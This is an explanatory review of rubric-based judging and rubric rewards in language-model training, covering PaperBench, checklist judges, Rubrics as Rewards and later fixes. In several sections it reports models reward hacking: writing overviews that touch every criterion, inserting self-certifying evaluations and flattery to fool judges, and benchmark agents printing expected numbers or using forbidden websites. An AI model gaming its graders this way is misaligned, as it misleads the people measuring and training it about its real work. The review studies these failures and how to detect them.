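Before grading, the researchers copy the agent's work to a fresh machine and rerun it from a single script, reproduce.sh. Only this second run can earn credit for execution and results, so an agent can't earn that credit by leaving behind a file of numbers copied from the paper. A submission without the script scores 0 on all Execution and Result Match leaves. The judge doesn't receive the source code when it grades a Result Match leaf, so a program that only printed the expected numbers might pass there,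 though it should fail the leaves that check the code.

Agents never see the rubric and have to work out from the paper what matters. This keeps them from writing code just to satisfy the leaves. The researchers also searched the agents' logs for forbidden websites, such as those with the authors' code, and gave 10 of the 646 runs a score of 0.

### Testing the PaperBench judge

Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues built an automatic judge. It grades each leaf separately, using the paper, the full rubric and the submission. If the code is too long, the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten.

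They tested it with JudgeEval, a set of partial replications of five papers in which people had graded every leaf. The results, averaged across papers, were:

| Judge model | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

PaperBench grades with o3-mini, which was almost as accurate as o1 at less than a tenth of the price. Its accuracy was 0.83, so it graded about one leaf in six wrongly. Wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel out in a total score, but less so when an agent has done very little, because then almost every possible error is a wrong pass.

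This judge's F1 of 0.83 is higher than the 0.709 of HealthBench's judge, but it isn't necessarily better. It is easier to tell whether a program ran than whether a reply shows enough caution. JudgeEval also treats the human grades as correct, whereas the HealthBench test measured how often the humans disagreed with each other.

JudgeEval also does not show how the judge would handle a submission designed to fool it. Starace and colleagues call for tests of this kind. They would matter most where an agent benefits from being wrongly passed, as it does when the score is also its training reward.

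Writing the rubrics took more work than judging with them. Each rubric took several weeks from the first reading of the paper to final approval, including several full days of an expert's work. The researchers found it hard to train other people to write rubrics well, and they suggest that models could help.

A lighter version, PaperBench Code-Dev, skips the second run and grades only the Code Development leaves. This lowers the cost of judging to about $10 a paper. But o1's scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, which suggests that code that looks right to a judge is weak evidence that the experiment works.

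### Replication scores since 2025

In the main 2025 experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 21.0%, followed by o1 at 13.2%. The other four models scored 6.0% or less. Many agents stopped early because they either judged the task finished or met a problem they couldn't solve. When the researchers removed the option to stop and told the agents to work in small steps, o1's score rose to 24.4% and Claude's fell to 16.1%. The scores thus depended heavily on the instructions and software around the model.

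For comparison, Starace and colleagues recruited people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%. Because it uses the best attempt, the human score represents a good expert more than a typical one.

Agents have improved greatly since then. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) uses rubrics to grade 93 replication tasks from several scientific fields. GPT-6 Astra earned 59.1% of the available credit and Claude Fable 5.1 58.2%, though these scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier 21% because the tasks are different. Full replication is still rare, as GPT-6 Astra scored above 90% on only 13 tasks. Average scores across models ranged from 34% for radio-frequency filters and related surfaces to 84% for computational materials science.

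Starace and colleagues warned that future models might have seen the answers in their training data. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), which also uses a rubric judge, every agent did worse on more recent papers. Agents remembering older work would explain this, but newer papers may also be harder to replicate in the hour each agent had.

### How reliable checklist judges are now

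Judges have improved too, but they still miss failures. For *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,011 answers to 842 instructions, each with a hand-corrected checklist of its requirements. Human annotators, or a program where one was available, determined which items each answer met. The researchers then gave the same job to language models and to a separate group of people.

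They report separate F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. They also rank the answers to each instruction by the share of items met and compare the rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when every pair is in the right order and −1 when every pair is reversed. The correlation includes only pairs in which one answer met every item the other met and at least one more.

| Judge | F1, "met" | F1, "not met" | Ranking |
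|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.848 | 0.282 | 0.230 |

Because 74.6% of the items were met, a judge that always answered "met" could score about 0.85 in the "met" column, as high as Qwen3-8B. In the "not met" column, even Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than people. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

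Judges were better at checking numbers and formatting than at assessing style or whether an answer suited a situation. They did worse when the instruction had many requirements and when stronger models had written the answers. Taking a majority vote over five attempts raised GLM-4.6's ranking correlation from 0.422 to 0.484, while turning off its step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.284.

Judging with the checklist worked better than asking which of two answers followed the instruction better overall. GLM-4.6's ranking correlation was 0.422 with the checklist and 0.270 without it. The stronger Gemini 3 Flash gained less, going from 0.513 to 0.572. Furuhashi and colleagues found much less consistent benefits in 2025, but their checklists came straight from a model. The human annotators also worked from the same criteria as the judges, as in FLASK, which gives the checklist some advantage.

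In finance, model judges agreed with experts slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compares three models with three experts on 4,052 checklist decisions about research reports. On average, a model and an expert agreed on 84.8% of decisions (kappa 0.694), while two experts agreed on 81.1% (kappa 0.622). The experts were also divided on 60% of the 616 decisions where the models disagreed with one another. The benchmark therefore keeps only criteria on which the models agree. This makes the grading more consistent, but it could also remove the criteria that require the most expertise.

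*BenGER* (2026), a test on German legal problems, gives more reason for caution. GPT-5.4 mini's average grade was within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' average, while the reviewers differed from each other by an average of 23.9 points on the same solution. Because an average can hide large errors in both directions, the researchers also tested whether the judge could replace a human expert. It passed for human-written solutions but failed for model-written ones. On whether the legal result was correct, its correlation with human grades fell from 0.76 for human-written solutions to 0.62 for model-written ones. A judge validated on human work therefore needs a separate test on model-written answers, since it will mostly grade those.

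## Turning a rubric score into a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an answer, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to write answers like those that earned high rewards. For mathematics and code, a program can often supply the reward by checking the final result, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A judge with a rubric can grade answers whose quality no program can check, such as a reply to a frightened patient, and the grade can serve as the reward.

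A benchmark's rubrics and judge need changes before they can provide a training reward. PaperBench has 20 rubrics, each of which took weeks to write, but training takes thousands of rubrics. The judge must also be cheap to run, because sixteen answers to each of 20,000 prompts make 320,000 answers to grade, or 2.4 million verdicts if rubrics average 7.5 criteria. Scores also need a common scale, because one rubric may offer 22 points and another 60.

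The judge's mistakes also do more damage in training than in a benchmark, where wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel out. When the judge wrongly passes an answer during training, the model becomes more likely to produce it, so it can drift toward the answers that the judge misgrades. Like the agents tested in PaperBench, the model doesn't see the rubric, but it can learn from thousands of rewards which answers the judge will pass.

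### Ranking answers with checklists

Rubric scores can be used more cautiously to rank answers for preference tuning, as Wu and colleagues did with Prometheus 2. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses a separate checklist for each instruction. A model wrote the checklists either from the instruction alone or with candidate answers also provided. In a blind comparison, GPT-4o rated the checklists written from the instruction alone as more natural, but it rated those based on candidate answers higher for objectivity, for covering one thing per item, and overall.

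The researchers wanted objective items because an undeserved reward often does more harm in reinforcement learning than a missed one. In early experiments, their models still sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, perhaps because an overview can touch on every requirement. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better.

### How Rubrics as Rewards works

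In *Rubrics as Rewards* (RaR, July 2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used rubrics to reward new answers throughout training. They had o3-mini and GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, working from each question and a reference answer. Each rubric had to contain 7 to 20 criteria, and the average was 7.5, close to the minimum.

Each criterion had to contain the facts needed to check it. One example requires the answer to name non-contrast helical CT as the most sensitive scan for stones in the ureter. A judge can check this without knowing anything about kidney stones. The rubric writer also labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the researchers turned the labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8. The reward is:

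r = Σ(w × c) ÷ Σw

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. RLVR is the special case with a single criterion, such as "the final answer is correct".

Suppose a model has to calculate a dose of bicarbonate, and the rubric for its answer has two Essential criteria, three Important ones, one Optional and one Pitfall, with weights that add up to 5.2. An answer that calculates the dose correctly but advises giving the full, unsafe amount might still meet one Essential criterion, two Important ones and the Optional one. Their weights add up to 2.7, so the answer scores 2.7 ÷ 5.2 = 0.52. HealthBench could subtract points for the dangerous advice. In RaR's formula, failing the Pitfall criterion only forfeits its weight of 0.8, which lowers the score by 0.8 ÷ 5.2 = 0.15.

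Giving Pitfall criteria a weight of +0.8 works only if they describe good behaviour, as in Gunjal and colleagues' example, "The response avoids misinformation". But in their instructions, they ask the rubric writer to begin pitfalls with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and to give them negative weights. If such a pitfall kept its wording but received the positive weight, the formula would reward responses that make the mistake.

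The formula describes explicit aggregation, in which the judge decides on each criterion separately and a program adds up the weights. Gunjal and colleagues also tried implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. A program then converts that score to a number between 0 and 1. This method needs only one judgment per answer, and the judge can treat a dangerous error as more serious than its weight suggests.

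Either kind of reward then goes into group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes 16 answers to the same prompt, and the judge scores each one. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Suppose the unsafe bicarbonate answer earns 0.52 and the other 15 answers average 0.35. The group's average is 0.36, so training makes the unsafe answer more likely. If the group's average were 0.60, training would make the same answer less likely.

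Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of scores within the group, so it puts prompts on a common scale even without RaR's division by the total weight. If all 16 answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### What the training achieved

In the most informative experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. They compared three rubric versions, all using implicit aggregation, with Likert scores, which are single ratings from 1 to 10 given without a rubric.

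| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, no reward | 20.4% |
| Likert score | 23.9% |
| Likert score, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

The paper says that even its weakest rubric variant significantly beats the Likert score with a reference, but the scores, 32.0% and 31.7%, don't support that. The setup in the bottom row appears to be the same as one that scored 37.2% in another of the paper's experiments, so a gap of about a point means little. For the same reason, the model-written rubrics may not be better than the physicians', though matching them would be impressive.

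The reference answer made a large difference, as it had for the judges in FLASK and Prometheus. Showing it to the judge raised the Likert result by 7.8 points, and showing it to the rubric writer raised the rubric result by 3.9. The size of the model that wrote the rubrics mattered less. Without references, the score was 31.9% with rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 32.7% with rubrics from a 72-billion-parameter one. Rubrics also had a benefit beyond the reference itself, since they beat the Likert score with a reference by 4.2 points.

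That advantage almost vanished in the larger experiment, where the researchers trained on the 20,000 medical prompts. The best rubric version reached 31.9% on HealthBench, the Likert score with a reference reached 31.6%, and the plain Likert score reached 24.9%. The paper's headline gain of 28% is the best rubric version's improvement over the plain Likert score. In the version Gunjal and colleagues published in 2026, the gain is 31%.

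Implicit aggregation produced the best results. With GPT-4o's rubrics, it led to a score of 31.9%, compared with 29.8% for the weighted sum. With o3-mini's rubrics the gap was wider, at 31.1% against 25.6%. The most successful reward was therefore a single overall score from a judge given the rubric. This weakens one of the paper's arguments for rubrics, that developers can trace a reward to particular criteria, because they can do so with the weighted sum but not with a single overall score.

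In another test with implicit aggregation, the score was 29.0% with generic criteria and 37.2% with prompt-specific ones. Removing the weights or the pitfalls did not lower the score, which was 37.6% without weights and 38.4% without pitfalls.

A bigger concern is that GPT-4o mini both gave the rewards and graded the main results. If the model had learned to exploit that judge's weaknesses, its test score would have risen too. The science experiment is a partial check because it used GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The best rubric version scored 38.6%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points over four runs, against 34.1% for the plain Likert score and 37.8% for the Likert score with a reference. These results are compatible with a real gain, but also with almost no gain.

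### What RaR took from earlier evaluations

HealthBench clearly influenced RaR. Gunjal and colleagues cite HealthBench and MultiChallenge, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, when they introduce rubrics as checklists. They also took training prompts, physicians' rubrics and their main medical test from HealthBench. RaR's formula is close to HealthBench's scoring rule without the negative points.

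RaR cites Prometheus 2 for the Likert baseline, the method that RaR was meant to improve on. The original Prometheus paper had already tested its judge as a possible reward model, but RaR used general models as judges and left specialised ones to future work. RaR doesn't cite PaperBench, even though PaperBench also scores answers by the weighted share of pass/fail criteria they meet. PaperBench may still have influenced RaR, but there is no sign that it did.

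Written criteria had also entered training through Constitutional AI, a method that guides training with one fixed set of principles for all tasks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces rubric rewards back to it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, describes largely independent efforts in evaluation, reinforcement learning and safety that converged on explicit criteria. That description fits PaperBench and RaR well, but it fits HealthBench and RaR less well because RaR depended so heavily on HealthBench.

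### When the score rises and the answers don't improve

Gunjal and colleagues suggested that separate, readable criteria might be harder to exploit than an opaque reward model, but they didn't test this. Later work found that models do exploit rubric rewards.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chasing the Tail* why mistakes about the best answers do the most harm. In the standard theory, training multiplies an answer's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. With β = 0.1, this factor is about 55 times as large for an answer with a reward of 0.9 as for one with a reward of 0.5. If the judge gives the 0.9 by mistake, training greatly amplifies the error. Confusing two poor answers hardly matters, because both remain rare.

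Rubrics were less reliable at comparing strong answers than weak ones. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from the prompts alone, then checked how often the rubric scores favored the same answer in a pair as a GPT-4.1 judge. The scores matched the judge's choice on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. The second figure is below 50% because the researchers counted ties as errors, and two good answers often meet all the same criteria.

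To break such ties, they gave GPT-4.1 the two highest-scoring answers to a prompt and asked it to refine the rubric to distinguish between them. In one medical case, GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the answer should call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Repeating this with varied answers from strong models raised agreement on good answers to 47.9%. With the initial rubrics, the model's win rate against a competitor fell rapidly after about 60 training steps, even though its reward was still rising. The refined rubrics delayed the start of this decline to about 160 steps. The HealthBench score rose from 30.0% to 35.1%.

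Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in fiction in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. They trained models on a single criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Models trained on a full, fixed rubric began to repeat phrases and occasionally inserted foreign words.

To address this, they added criteria one at a time, gave the newest half the weight, and had the judge compare answers in pairs. Performance kept improving beyond 1,000 steps, and human annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench, the method improved the score by 14.6% with only 13 general criteria, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric and 13.5% for HealthBench's own rubrics for each conversation.

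Some reward hacking exploits the judge more than the rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Hacking occurs when training raises the bias while true quality stays flat or falls. The biases include higher scores for long answers, flattery and answers that certify their own quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes an earlier case in which models added wordy evaluations of their own work to fool the judge, and the researchers responded by adding criteria against this.

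True quality is hard to observe, but a second judge can help show whether it is improving. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. If one judge were only more lenient, the gap between their scores would stay constant, so when the training judge's scores rise while the other's fall, the model is probably learning to score well with the training judge without improving. A check like this would have made RaR's main results more convincing.

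*Rubric Dropout* also proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step so that the rubric keeps changing. Motwani and colleagues tried random dropping too. Compared with a fixed full rubric, it raised the win rate on one fiction benchmark from 57.5% to 65.7% but lowered it on another from 61.1% to 55.4%. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flaws in the rubrics before training, which would work alongside either approach.

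### Reusing expert criteria and generating new ones

Physicians can't write a rubric for every training prompt, but their criteria may be reusable. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) grouped similar HealthBench criteria and condensed them by hand into 29 general ones, such as not inventing clinical details. For each prompt, a language model picks the relevant criteria, about 11.5 on average.

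Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on HealthBench's health data tasks and graded them with the physicians' original rubrics. Training on the 29 criteria worked about as well as training on those original rubrics, and better than training on rubrics GPT-4.1 had written for each prompt. Selecting the criteria relevant to each prompt was essential, as the 8-billion-parameter model scored 34.5% with selection and 5.1% when every criterion applied to every prompt. They trained each version only once, so small differences between methods are uncertain, but the effect of selection is far too large to dismiss. The saving in expert labour depends on physicians having written the original criteria.

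Rubrics that a model writes unaided are often generic. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had Qwen3-14B write rubrics for HealthBench prompts and used them to grade answers. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores from the physicians' rubrics. Showing the model physicians' rubrics for 20 similar prompts raised this to 0.55. For a prompt about a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit, the unaided rubric included criteria for urgent transfer and a list of warning signs, but left out much of the physicians' practical advice on what to do while waiting. The rubric written with examples was more specific but repetitive, since it both rewarded advice to transfer and penalised its absence.

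A moderate correlation doesn't show whether a rubric is a good target for training. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly on 105 HealthBench prompts in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*. They had GPT-5.6 Terra edit its answers to meet every criterion in a generated rubric, then regraded the answers with the physicians' rubrics. With rubrics from Claude Opus 5, the edited answers met 11% of the physicians' criteria that the original answers had missed. With rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gain was not statistically significant.

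The reverse edit had a much larger effect. When the model changed its answers to fail the generated rubric, the edited answers no longer met 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had met. Generated rubrics could therefore show that an answer had become worse, but they gave a strong model little guidance on how to improve its answers.

This seems to conflict with RaR, where model-written rubrics did as well as physicians' rubrics, but the experiments differed. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model with many obvious faults, and their best rubrics drew on reference answers. Skalnes and colleagues started with good answers from a much stronger model, and their rubric writers saw only the prompt. They also edited each answer once, rather than training a model on thousands of prompts. Still, their result fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that rubrics written from prompts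 alone were least reliable when the answers were already good.
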